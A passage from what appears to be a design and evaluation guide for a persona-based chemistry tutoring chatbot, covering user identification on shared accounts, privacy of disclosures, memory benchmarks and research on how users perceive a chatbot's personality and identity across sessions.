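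Mara can misidentify a user in two ways. If she takes Sam for a stranger, Sam has to explain about moles again. If she takes the mother for Sam, she may disclose what Sam said, and the software may save the mother's words in Sam's profile, where they will mislead later sessions. The developer should therefore require more certainty before using a profile than before ignoring one. Let $p$ be the probability that the match is right, $C$ the harm from a wrong match and $q$ the inconvenience of asking. Asking is worthwhile when $(1-p)C>q$. If a wrong match is twenty times as bad as asking, Mara should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

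The wording of the question also matters. If Mara asks "Is that Sam, still worrying about Friday?", she reveals a private detail to someone who may not be Sam. She can ask "Who have I got today?" instead, and teach chemistry without using any personal details until she has an answer.

### What the mother may hear

A chatbot that knows who it is talking to must still decide what it may tell that person. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark of assistants that serve many people from one shared memory in clinics, offices, schools and households. Under one of its medical rules, a relative may learn the time of a patient's appointment but not the test results. The assistant always receives the requester's true identity, so any forbidden disclosure is a failure to apply the rules.

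The main score is $U(1-A)(1-F)$, where $U$ is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers in full, $A$ is the failure rate on requests it should refuse or answer only in part, and $F$ is the failure rate after someone asks it to forget something. An assistant with $U=0.9$ and $A=F=0.2$ scores 0.58, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Across 2,218 test questions, no system did well on all three measures. Giving the assistant the whole history often produced the best overall score but cost the most, while systems that retrieved selected memories still leaked forbidden or deleted information.

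Mara's specification allows her to report progress to the mother. If Sam mentions wanting to drop chemistry and asks her to keep it quiet, she shouldn't include that in the report. A tester should check the memory stores as well as the replies, because a leaked fact might sit in another user's store for weeks before it appears in a reply. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to do this by planting private facts about each user, then searching for them in the other users' stores.

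The software can also store facts under the wrong person when people talk about each other. If the mother says that Sam has a dentist's appointment on Thursday, it may save the fact under her name instead of Sam's. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested four memory systems on synthetic conversations among families, friends and other groups. On questions about who had said or thought something, a version that indexed facts by the person they concerned scored 0.78, while the ordinary systems scored 0.25 to 0.46. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, answered the questions, so the gain is more informative than the absolute scores.

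The word "my" is also ambiguous when several people write to the same memory. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links each question to a particular person in a simulated workplace, so the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best memory system averaged 46.0%. On first-person questions, no system reached 47%, and the best memory system only matched an ordinary search by meaning. Scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that a basic search system had failed. Even so, plain keyword search averaged 43.2%, better than four of the five memory systems. Software that condenses a conversation into notes can discard who said what.

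### Remembering a date and knowing that it has changed

A chatbot can remember a user's messages saying that a test was on Friday and then moved to Tuesday, and still plan for Friday. Memory benchmarks often combine remembering messages and acting on the latest information in one score. The most widely used may be LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about long chat histories with an assistant. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) explains that the questions cover facts from the user, facts from the assistant, preferences, evidence spread over several sessions, dates, and facts that have changed. Some questions have no answer in the history, and the system should say so. According to *MoM* (2026), a history in the standard version averages 47.7 sessions.

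*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published LongMemEval scores of 68% to 85%. Only 78 of the 500 questions concern facts that have changed, so a system that got all of those wrong and the rest right would score 84.4%, near the top of that range. Mara's developer therefore needs the separate score for changed facts.

The grading rule, which *HEAMS* (2026) reproduces, also accepts a reply that includes old information, as long as it gives the updated answer. This rightly allows replies such as "It was on Friday, but it's now on Tuesday". But *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) objects that such scoring doesn't penalise a system for relying on obsolete memories when its final answer looks right. Its benchmark, Memora, deducts marks for using outdated or deleted information. The models it tested often used such information, and specialised memory systems helped only a little. *MoM* instead counts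 stale answers, which are wrong answers that match the old value. For Mara, this would distinguish a plan that ends on Friday from one with an invented date.

Chatbots do worse when a request depends on a past fact that the user doesn't mention. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 80,299 messages in 50 real group chats that included an assistant. Some questions asked about the past directly, while others were requests that relied on it implicitly, such as a reminder about booking tickets. In one chat, the group had moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April, and a reply lost marks for using the old date.

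The best memory system recovered 62.1% of the facts when asked directly, compared with 57.0% for the same language model with the full history in its input. On requests for help, which were scored on a different scale, the memory system scored 0.247 and the model with the full history scored 0.431. With the full history, the model scored 0.505 on requests that depended on one memory, but 0.303 on requests that depended on conflicting old and new values.

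To find out why, Hu and colleagues followed 497 facts that appeared in both kinds of question. Six memory systems recalled but failed to use between 21% and 27% of them. Of all the unused facts, 36% never reached the model, often because the request shared few words with the stored message. The other 64% were in the model's input, but it didn't apply them. Better search could help with the missing facts, but the model also needs to treat retrieved facts as constraints on its reply. A tester should therefore ask Mara both "When is my test?" and "Can you plan my revision?"

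One remedy is to remove the old value before the model sees it. *MoM* compares pairs of retrieved messages that are similar in meaning but have different dates. A model decides whether they give different values for the same thing. If they do, the software uses the dates to drop the earlier message, so the model doesn't have to judge which is older. This would work for Sam's correction, but the latest message isn't always right. If the mother later wrote "Isn't the test on Monday?", the software might discard Tuesday. Other facts expire without a correction. Friday's test is over by Saturday, and Al-Ratrout and colleagues point out that a hobby may stay in a profile indefinitely if the user gives it up without saying so. Mara's developer could store an expiry date with the test and record who supplied each fact.

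### When nothing from the past is needed

Most of these tests deliberately include questions about the past, so they can't show how often a real conversation depends on it. Neither can the ANCHOR audit, in which companions recalled the user's state at about the rate expected from guessing. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between ten people and an AI companion, with 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on something outside the current thread. For those messages, the furthest message needed was a median of 2,157 messages back.

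An average over all messages can hide this. Overall, the five most recent messages included one that the reply needed in 95.9% of cases, but this fell to 2.2% when the reply depended on something distant. A developer who saw only the overall figure might decide that Mara needs no memory store.

Models were also poor at telling when a reply needed earlier messages. A detector that read the user's message and the three before it scored 0.530 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model given no earlier messages never referred to the past unnecessarily, but it did so 60.8% of the time when given ten messages regardless of relevance. Labelling the same ten messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat" made models use them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even where the reply needed nothing from the past. These figures don't measure whether people like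 such reminders, but a test made up only of memory questions would reward a chatbot for bringing up the past every time.

These figures are provisional. Models produced the labels and people audited them, and the 3.4% is only 40 of 1,169 messages. Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages, and three had no message in the test that depended on earlier sessions. A pupil with a tutor may also refer back more often than someone chatting with a companion. Still, Behnam and colleagues give Mara's developer good reason to include ordinary questions in the test.

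### A test week for Mara

The tester can combine all four checks in one invented week. On Monday, Sam tells Mara that the test is on Friday and mentions wanting to drop chemistry, but asks her to keep that quiet. On Tuesday, the mother introduces herself and says that Sam has a dentist's appointment on Thursday evening. On Wednesday, Sam says that the test has moved to the following Tuesday. The messages below arrive on Thursday, each in a new session on the shared account.

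| Who is typing | Message | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | "Hi, where were we?" | Asks who it is | Mentions moles or the test |
| Sam, who gives a name | "Can you plan my revision?" | Ends the plan on Monday and leaves this evening free | Plans for Friday, or thinks the mother is seeing the dentist |
| Sam, who gives a name | "Which of us has the test?" | "You do" | "I do" |
| The mother, who says who she is | "How's Sam getting on?" | Reports progress with moles | Treats her as the pupil, or mentions dropping chemistry |
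| The mother, who says who she is | "Does Sam want to give up chemistry?" | Says that she passes on progress and suggests asking Sam | Confirms it, or lies |
| Sam, who gives a name | "Is a mole of iron heavier than a mole of carbon?" | Asks what Sam thinks | Brings up the dentist |

The tester should repeat the week with different private facts and the logins in a different order. The tester should also report disclosures separately from other failures, because Mara can't take back what she has told Sam's mother, whereas a wrong date can be corrected in the next message.

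## Measuring whether users perceive one identity

Every test so far scores what Mara writes, not whether Sam perceives the same Mara on Thursday as on Monday. For most traits, a chatbot's answers to a personality questionnaire don't show how users perceive it, although they are a common and easy shortcut.

### Why the chatbot's own answers are not enough

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o and recruited 500 people, one for each chatbot. Each chatbot's prompt set one of five broad personality traits to an extreme and assigned one of five jobs, such as interviewing a job applicant, planning a trip or explaining a difficult topic. Each chatbot filled in three standard personality questionnaires. Each user completed one task with their chatbot, then rated it on the shortest of the three questionnaires.

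The chatbots' self-ratings were similar across all three questionnaires, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.88. The self-ratings correlated much less with users' ratings, at 0.58 for agreeableness, 0.33 for neuroticism, 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.23 for openness and 0.20 for extraversion.

The results for the chatbots that explained a topic are the most relevant to Mara. For each trait, the table shows the difference in average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, between ten tutors with a "high" prompt and ten with a "low" prompt.

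| Trait in the prompt | Gap in the tutors' own scores | Gap in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Neuroticism | 3.71 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 3.50 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 3.36 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.87 | 0.03 |

If a developer changed an extremely careful tutor into an extremely careless one, the questionnaire score would therefore fall sharply, but users would notice almost no difference. One reason may be that a short lesson gives a tutor few chances to show most traits. Questionnaires written for people also include items irrelevant to the chatbot's job, such as one about loving surprise parties.

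People show a similar mismatch. Zou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's ratings of themselves correlated with other people's ratings of them at only 0.36 on average, close to the chatbots' average of 0.32 over the five traits. Each chatbot also had only one user, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between raters. Developers still can't infer what users perceive from a chatbot's answers to the questionnaire.

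The chatbots' own scores also barely predicted how users rated the experience, with no correlation above 0.19. Users' ratings of the chatbots' personalities were better predictors, with correlations reaching 0.76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. That figure may be inflated, since the same person gave both ratings and someone who enjoyed the chat might rate everything highly. Zou and colleagues also trained a model on the transcripts and users' ratings, and its scores matched users' impressions better on average than the chatbots' own answers did. A developer could use such a model to screen new versions of Mara, but would have to collect users' ratings first.

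A chatbot's answers can also reveal a change that users don't see. For example, Fraile Navarro's agents chatted normally but called themselves Claude when asked.

### What repeated use adds

Zou and colleagues' users met their chatbot only once, so the study can't show whether an impression lasts. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022), 34 people used each of three stress-tracking chatbots for four days. The chatbots, called Emily, Diane and Isabel, followed scripts written to sound extraverted, average or introverted. On the fourth day with each one, users described its personality in their own words and then rated its extraversion from 1 to 5.

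Users gave the extraverted chatbot a mean extraversion rating of 4.01, the average one 3.41 and the introverted one 3.32. Even the introverted chatbot scored slightly above the mean for people (3.23). Users took its formal, concise language as a sign of conscientiousness rather than introversion. Mara's dryness relies on similar cues, so pupils may find her efficient rather than dry.

In free descriptions, users called the average chatbot "robotic" and "clinical" more often than the introverted one, although the two scored almost the same on the extraversion scale. Users also wrote more to the introverted chatbot, about 52 words per stressful event compared with 36 for the average one, even though 21 of the 34 liked the extraverted chatbot best. The amount people write is therefore a doubtful measure of liking, and an even more doubtful measure of perceived identity.

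Völkel and colleagues collected one set of ratings per chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether impressions had changed over the four days. They also warn that meeting three chatbots in a row may have exaggerated the contrast between them. Since each chatbot had its own name, participants had no reason to wonder whether two of them were the same.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, collected repeated ratings of a single chatbot. They recruited people who already used a companion on Replika or Character.ai and had them talk once a week to a generic "Study Bot". Its prompt was little more than an instruction to be an AI companion that listened and kept its replies short. From the second week, the bot also received the user's earlier chats. Of the 110 people who began the study, 84 remained by the fourth week.

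Hwang and colleagues compared users' ratings of the bot on 22 measures with their earlier ratings of their own companions. The gap widened significantly on 16 measures in week two, and the ratings began to converge in week three. For perceived intelligence, the gap was 0.01 points in week one, 0.81 in week two, 0.48 in week three and 0.24 in week four.

The word "converge" needs care because nine of the 22 measures still differed significantly in week four, about as many as in week one. Most of the movement was a recovery from the dip in week two. The gap in how intense the relationship felt was 0.92 at the start and 0.81 at the end. Hwang and colleagues estimate that the gaps on most of the converging measures would have closed after five to eight sessions, but this extrapolates beyond the four weeks they observed. Some of the recovery may also reflect dropout, if people who disliked the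 bot were more likely to leave.

The study also can't separate the effects of persona and familiarity. Everyone used the same bot, which had almost no persona and could access their chat history. No group used a bot with a fuller persona or one without access to past chats. Users might have warmed to the bot because they got used to it, because it remembered them, or because they expected it to be like the companion they already had. The last explanation has some support, since users' ratings of their own companions predicted their ratings of the bot on every measure.

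Mara's developer therefore couldn't conclude from high ratings after a month that pupils had noticed Mara's persona, because a chatbot with hardly any character can earn them too. A fall in ratings at the second session wouldn't show that Mara had changed either, since Study Bot's ratings fell in week two although its instructions stayed the same.

### What people miss when their partner changes

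A limited search found no blind experiment on persona switching, in which users don't know whether the chatbot's character has changed between sessions, though it may have missed one. In the closest experiments, researchers either moved an agent from one device to another or secretly replaced one human partner with another.

Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues (2013), in *Do i remember you?*, sent 45 people on a treasure hunt with a virtual agent that moved from a screen to a mobile phone. Memory did not give people a strong sense that it was the same agent. However, each of the three conditions had only 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. A longer study by Koay, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Prototyping Realistic Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction for the Study of Agent Migration*, had only nine participants.

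Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Migratable AI*, varied identity and memory separately. Their 72 participants prepared for a mock job interview with a smart speaker, then met a receptionist robot and a talking television. For half of the participants, all three devices had the same voice, and the robot and television took on the speaker's look. Independently of this, for half of the participants, the devices passed on information about the participant, such as their name and nervousness about the interview.

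In the study by Tejwani and colleagues, a shared look and voice raised social presence, the feeling of being with someone, from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale up to 1. Shared information didn't significantly change social presence (0.58 against 0.56), though it did make the agents more likeable. Social presence doesn't measure whether users perceive one agent. One participant, whose devices looked and sounded alike but had forgotten everything, said "it didn't feel that my agent was there". They don't report asking participants whether the three agents were the same one, so we can't tell from their results how common that reaction was.

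An older experiment, reported in *Maintaining the Identity of Dynamically Embodied Agents* (Martin, O'Hare and colleagues, 2005), tested something similar. Thirty-one people saw a virtual character and then three replacements, and rated how recognisable each replacement would be as the original, from 0 to 7. Some replacements kept one visual feature, such as a hat or a colour scheme, and others were unrelated control characters. On average, every kind of feature scored above the controls, but the best kind averaged only about 3.5. Scores also varied between colour schemes. Keeping a wasp's black and yellow scored 3.68, whereas keeping a duller blue and green scored 0.97, below the controls. A test of Mara that relied on one trait or one joke could mislead in the same way, because the result might depend on which one was chosen.

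Experiments with human partners suggest that people can miss very large changes. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students discussed a cartoon by text for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds at a time, the software secretly connected each student to someone discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, the students learned that this might have happened and could win $3 for saying correctly whether it had. Depending on the analysis, 27% to 42% failed to notice.

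In the first of the two studies, 58% of the students said that their conversation had been crossed with another, as did 40% of a comparison group whose partners never changed. In the second study, the figures were 67% and 20%. The comparison groups had only ten people each, so their rates are rough, but they show how much suspicion an experiment can create by itself.

In *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) replaced one message in each person's chat with a planted one that made no sense there. To identify guessers, they then showed people the transcript and asked them to find the planted message. Of the 53 who said they had received one, 11 picked a line nowhere near it. With unreliable guessers excluded, 26 of 68 people had missed the planted message. Similarly, in face-to-face encounters described in *Hey, Can You Watch My Stuff?*,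 a conference abstract by Yu, Cooney and colleagues, most people looking after a stranger's belongings didn't notice when someone else came back for them.

The students in the text experiments had only just met, and the switches happened mid-conversation. Sam has known Mara longer and might be more alert to a change, but might also have forgotten how she sounded after three days.

### A same-agent study, step by step

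The study below compares Mara with a changed version under the same name. The changed version must differ clearly in character but teach equally well. The two versions are called "dry Mara" and "warm Mara".

1. **Check that the personas differ.** Give people who know nothing about the study pairs of transcripts and ask whether the same character wrote both. Galantucci and Roberts used similar judges, who misclassified only one of 20 crossed conversations in their first study and four of 20 in their second. If readers can't tell the two Maras apart with the text in front of them, a pupil has no chance.
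2. **Set up three groups.** One meets the same persona in both sessions. Another meets one persona first and the other second. The third meets the underlying model both times, with only the name Mara and an instruction to teach chemistry. Half of the people in each of the first two groups should start with dry Mara and half with warm Mara. Otherwise, a preference for warmth could look like an effect of switching.
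3. **Keep everything else the same.** All groups need the same model, page, picture and memory store. If the changed Mara also forgot the first lesson, the study couldn't tell whether people had reacted to her character or to the lost history.
4. **Run the first lesson.** Make it long enough for the persona to show, and include moments that bring it out, such as a wrong answer or a request for the solution. Afterwards, ask for personality ratings but don't mention identity.
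5. **Wait.** The gap should match normal use, which for Sam is three days. At the start of the second session, the software randomly decides who meets the changed persona. The same-persona and switched groups have had identical first sessions up to then, so the switch can't affect who comes back.
6. **Run a second lesson on a new topic.** Neither the participants nor anyone who talks to them should know who is in which group.
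7. **Ask the questions in a fixed order.** Leave the ones that reveal the purpose until last.
8. **Explain the switch.** Tell participants what the study varied and why. Pupils of Sam's age also need a parent's consent before they begin.

| Order | Question after the second lesson | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Describe today's tutor in your own words." | First impression, before a scale suggests one |
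| 2 | "How dry, warm, patient and careful was the tutor?" (1–7 each) | Perceived personality, for comparison with the first session |
| 3 | "How much did it feel like being with someone?" (1–7, plus related items) | Social presence |
| 4 | "The tutor knew who I was and what we had done before." (1–7) | Feeling recognised |
| 5 | "Did you notice anything unusual?" | Whether people mention a change unprompted |
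| 6 | "Was today's tutor the same character as last time?" (yes or no, then 0–7) | Same-agent judgement about character |
| 7 | "Did today's tutor seem to be the one who taught you last time?" (yes or no) | Same-agent judgement about shared history |
| 8 | "For some people, we changed the tutor's personality. If you think we changed yours, what was different, and where?" (with both transcripts) | Whether people noticed what the study varied |

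To measure social presence, the tester could use the 13 items on engagement, social richness and realism that Tejwani and colleagues adapted from an existing inventory. A longer scale, such as the one De Freitas and colleagues use for identity discontinuity in AI companions, could supplement the sixth question.

The sixth and eighth questions measure different things. One pupil may notice that Mara has become warmer and still consider her the same Mara, while another may say "same" without having noticed the change. A count of same-agent judgements would not distinguish between them.

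The tester could also measure the effect of memory by testing each persona group with the memory store on and off, similar to how Tejwani and colleagues crossed identity with information. Ru suggests keeping everything that users can perceive the same and changing only what they are told, for instance whether the agent is a repaired original or a new copy.

### Forty out of fifty

Suppose 50 people in each group finish the study. When the persona stays the same, 40 of them say that they met the same character. When it switches, 25 do. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of

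$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{50}+\frac{0.50\times0.50}{50}}\approx0.091.$$

The 95% interval is $0.30\pm1.96\times0.091$, or about 12 to 48 percentage points. Changing the persona made people less likely to see one identity, but the effect could be modest or very large.

The 80% who said "same" when nothing had changed would be weak evidence on their own that the persona mattered, because people have reasons to say "same" that are unrelated to Mara's character, including the name, the picture and not having been told of a change. If 40 of the 50 people in the switched group had also said "same", the matching results would suggest that the persona hardly mattered. The 50% who said "different" after the switch are just as hard to interpret alone, because 20% said so without a switch.

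Suppose that 38 of the 50 people (76%) in the group without a persona say "same". That is 4 points below the group with an unchanged persona, and the interval for the difference is about −12 to 20 points. In this example, switching personas reduces the sense of sameness, but the study can't show that having a persona increases it. A tutor without a persona might do as well if its name, manner and memory stay constant.

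The answers about noticing help to explain the 25 people who said "same" after the switch:

| Switched group | Said "same" | Said "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Identified what had changed | 10 | 20 |
| Did not identify it | 15 | 5 |

Ten people saw the change and accepted it. Fifteen missed it, so their answers don't show whether they would have minded. The five who said "different" but couldn't explain why may have been guessing, or may have sensed something they couldn't put into words. They should stay in the main comparison, because removing them after seeing the results could distort it. Galantucci and Roberts excluded five of the 20 people in their second study for inconsistent answers, which is enough to change a percentage noticeably. A tester who wants a rule for excluding people should write it down in advance and report the results with and without it.

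Fifty people per group is enough to detect a drop of 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65%, a tester would need about 140 per group. Some people will also fail to return. Hwang and colleagues lost 14% of their participants between the first and second weeks, and at that rate a tester would need to start with 58 people to finish with 50.

Even a well-run two-session study may underestimate what a regular user would notice, since someone who has met Mara once has little to compare her with. Ru recommends confirming that users see the agent as a particular individual before changing it, and asking again later, because the change may feel strange only at first. For Mara, researchers would recruit pupils who have used her for some weeks, switch her persona for half of them, and repeat the same-agent questions after several more lessons.

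## Choosing how much persona and memory to show

The developer can use a same-agent study to test whether pupils recognise Mara on Thursday, but not to decide how often she should mention Leeds or bring up Monday's lesson. Such references can make a chatbot feel more like someone in particular, but they can also bore people, confuse them or make them feel watched.

### When the persona crowds out the user

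A chatbot can stick so closely to its persona that it stops responding to what the user says. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) trained BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, on lines from PersonaChat conversations. A line earned a reward of 1 if it followed from the persona and −1 if it contradicted the persona. They built two versions, GOLD and VaRMI, which used the same rewards but weighted the lines differently. Ninety people then had one short chat each, 30 with each trained version and 30 with the original. These participants saw the persona only after the chat, when they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

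| Version | How well it represented its persona | Quality of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

GOLD was the most faithful to its persona and had the lowest-rated conversations. Several users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona, and some said the chat felt almost scripted. The original was less consistent. It told one user it was a professional musician, then said it had never learned an instrument because its parents were police officers.

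The choice of training lines may be partly responsible. Shea and Yu left out neutral lines, such as "That sounds exhausting", which neither follow from the persona nor contradict it. As a result, nothing in this training rewarded the chatbot for responding to its partner. But VaRMI used the same lines without losing quality, so training for consistency doesn't have to make the conversation worse.

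The quality ratings are weak evidence on their own. GOLD's drop from the original is about one and a half standard errors. VaRMI's gain is half a standard error and was significant only after correcting for differences between raters. The complaints make the problem more believable, as does the similar result for the first PersonaChat model, which people found less engaging with a persona than without one.

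A prompt could cause the same fault in Mara by telling her to show her personality in every reply. She may then answer a question about moles with an anecdote about Leeds, though most of her persona should show in how she teaches. The consistency scores described earlier wouldn't detect this problem, because the anecdote doesn't contradict anything. A tester can instead count the replies that mention Mara's life when Sam hasn't asked about it, and the replies that don't address Sam's last message.

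### How strong a personality people prefer

Designers can choose a chatbot's manner separately from its biography. Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, had 150 people plan a trip with a chatbot that had a personality but no life story. Its five broad traits were all low, all medium or all high. People rated the medium version above the low one on intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and intention to adopt it. The medium version scored significantly higher than the high one only on intelligence and likeability, so the study provides weaker evidence against high trait levels than against low ones.

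The low version still had a personality, since low agreeableness and conscientiousness describe someone cold and careless. Ratings were also higher when the chatbot's traits were closer to the user's. Most people probably score near the middle on most traits, so the medium chatbot may have done well partly because it resembled more of its users.

In *Interacting with a Chatbot-Based Advising System*, Kuhail, Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied a setting closer to Mara's. Forty-three university students each used three versions of an academic advising chatbot, which gave the same scripted advice in different styles. The scores below are averages out of 5.

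| Personality | Perceived authenticity | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.92 | 4.03 |
| Extroverted | 3.95 | 3.79 |
| Conscientious | 3.23 | 3.60 |

The students' ratings of the three versions differed significantly overall for authenticity, but not for trust. Every student rated all three versions, yet the researchers used tests meant for separate groups, which may have hidden a real difference in trust. The data support the claim that some personalities seem more authentic than others, but not Kuhail and colleagues' broader conclusion that personality has a positive effect on authenticity, because no version lacked a personality.

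The comments show that style affects other judgements. Students described the versions they didn't prefer as incompetent or unhelpful, although every version gave the same advice. Some found the agreeable and extroverted versions so positive that they seemed unreal, and others thought the extroverted one too informal for the job. More than a quarter liked the conscientious version best.

Mara, who is brief and careful, resembles the conscientious adviser. Her developer should expect some pupils to find her cold, and should check whether those pupils also think she teaches badly. Making her gush would be risky, because other pupils might find it false.

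### Letting the user adjust the personality

If people want different things from a chatbot, a developer could let them choose. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to set eight aspects of a chatbot's personality, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. They talked with it about stress before a deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and leading a difficult team. After each exchange, they could move one slider.

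People tended not to change engagement and decency, and tended to change neuroticism, subservience and instability the most. Preferences also shifted within a conversation. When discussing the nightmare, 63.3% of people moved settings up and down in response to the chatbot's replies.

Average trust in AI generally was 3.57 out of 5 before the tasks, and average trust in this chatbot was 3.85 afterwards. Because these are different measures and no group used a chatbot with a fixed personality, the higher second score may have had nothing to do with the sliders. A quarter of the participants said the sliders had little effect. Others found some settings rude or unpleasant, and one said the chatbot's harshness was affecting how they saw their team and their own ability to lead.

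Each person completed the study in one sitting, so it can't show how adjustable personalities affect recognition in a later session. Ru's model suggests that people accept changes they have chosen. But if Sam set Mara to joke less on Monday and the software didn't save the setting, on Thursday Mara would seem to have changed by herself.

Participants asked for ready-made personalities and clearer labels, and one found it hard to imagine the sliders' combined effect. Mara's developer could therefore offer a single control with three labelled levels of humour, and save the choice in Sam's profile so that it doesn't apply when the mother logs in. Honesty, safety and the rule about trying first should not be adjustable, because Sam could easily use a subservience slider to get the answers the night before a test.

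### Quoting or paraphrasing what the user said

The developer of a chatbot with a memory store has to decide how openly the chatbot should refer to what it has stored. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, compared three ways. Once a week for three weeks, a scripted chatbot talked to 169 people about flossing, in sessions of three to five minutes.

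| Version | How it referred to the week before |
|---|---|
| None | Mentioned the earlier topic but not the person's answers |
| Verbatim | Repeated the person's exact words: "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'" |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the answer: "Last week you said that your teeth hurt" |

In the final week, people rated the verbatim and paraphrasing chatbots as more engaged and more intelligent than the one that never mentioned their answers, but they were no keener to continue using them and didn't write longer replies. At least in conversations about flossing, seeming to listen may not be enough to make people want to return to a chatbot.

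The evidence on privacy is weaker. Only one of six questions showed a significant difference. People in the verbatim group were more concerned than those in the "none" group that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information. If quotation had no effect and the questions were independent, at least one of the six would still show a significant difference about a quarter of the time. Answers to two other questions leaned the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Average concern was below the midpoint of the scale on every question in every group, but it might be higher for a more sensitive topic than flossing.

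Interviews with 15 of the participants suggest why the wording matters. One said the paraphrasing chatbot was like a friend who remembered something from their last meeting. Another found it "unnerving" that the verbatim chatbot remembered, though several interviewees said their surprise wore off. When the interviewees saw all three versions, ten preferred paraphrase, five preferred quotation, and all 15 ranked "none" last. Those who liked quotation tended to see the chatbot as a tool and valued an exact record of what they had said. One said that reading their own words back reminded them that they had agreed to try something.

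Even an accurate reference to an earlier conversation can embarrass people. One interviewee felt self-conscious when the chatbot mentioned how rarely they flossed. Mara should therefore probably quote Sam's commitments ("You said you'd try three mole problems") but paraphrase difficulties gently, and mention them only when necessary. The researchers had written the paraphrases in advance for each kind of answer. A language model writing its own could change Sam's meaning, so the developer should check paraphrases against the original messages.

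A chatbot that never mentions past conversations may still be storing them, so it isn't necessarily more private. Everyone in the flossing study knew that the researchers were storing their answers, including those whose answers never came up again. Storage can be less obvious in commercial systems. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory now builds long-term profiles from ordinary conversation in the background, without users asking it to save anything. If Mara keeps notes, Sam should be able to find that out even if she never quotes one.

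### Claiming to know the user

A chatbot can also describe its relationship with the user before it has shown that it remembers anything. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared two such descriptions. The "Familiar" chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember people and get to know them. The "Stranger" chatbot said it would forget them, and that this would help it stay free of judgement.

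The study had 127 participants, who each talked to one of the chatbots twice, about a day apart. In one session it asked emotional questions, about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other it asked factual ones, about things like favourite books and cooking. About half of the people had the emotional questions first. The better framing depended on that order, as these significant differences in ratings out of 7 show:

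| Order of questions | Rating | Familiar | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional first | Comfort in sharing, first session | 5.20 | 5.92 |
| Factual first | Wish to continue, first session | 5.48 | 4.43 |
| Factual first | Wish to continue, second session | 5.24 | 4.27 |
| Factual first | Enjoyment, second session | 5.70 | 4.77 |

When the factual questions came first, the two groups no longer differed significantly in comfort. One participant in the Familiar group said books and music had been safe topics to start with, and that they might have been less open if the chatbot had begun with social connections. The framing made no significant difference to comfort, enjoyment or the wish to continue when results were averaged over both orders and both kinds of question. If the experiment had consisted of a single emotional session, the Stranger would have looked like the better design.

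In the second session, the Familiar chatbot also displayed the earlier conversation on screen, so the study can't separate the effect of its words from the effect of seeing that conversation. The first-session differences must come from the words, because there was no earlier conversation to display. But the study had no neutral introduction for comparison, so the lower comfort could mean that the promise to remember put people off or that the promise to forget reassured them. Each combination of framing and order had only about 32 people, so the result needs repeating.

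Participants' comments support both explanations. Some Stranger participants felt anonymous and less judged, while one Familiar participant suspected that the chatbot was "getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info". Forgetting also had drawbacks. One Stranger participant called the lack of memory refreshing but said that it wasn't relationship building. Another heard that the chatbot wouldn't save the conversation, expected it to ask for secrets, and was disappointed by its broad questions.

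It is safer for Mara to open with chemistry. She shouldn't tell a new pupil that they are going to become close, and on a shared account she can't honestly say "I know you" until she has found out who is typing. Cox and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer to keep a conversation off the record. This would suit Sam's remark about dropping chemistry, but only if the software deletes the remark. In the experiment, the researchers logged what people told the Stranger, though they did not read it. If a product did the same, the offer would be false.

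### When the memory is wrong

The flossing chatbot followed a script, so it had few chances to misremember. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, describe a more realistic test, in which 19 people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. PAIR, the companion, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and held 1,093 sessions with them. In interviews afterwards, people reported several kinds of memory failure:

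- Twelve said that PAIR had forgotten something.
- Six described confusion about when events had happened or how they were related.
- Nine said that their corrections hadn't lasted, or that they had eventually stopped making them.

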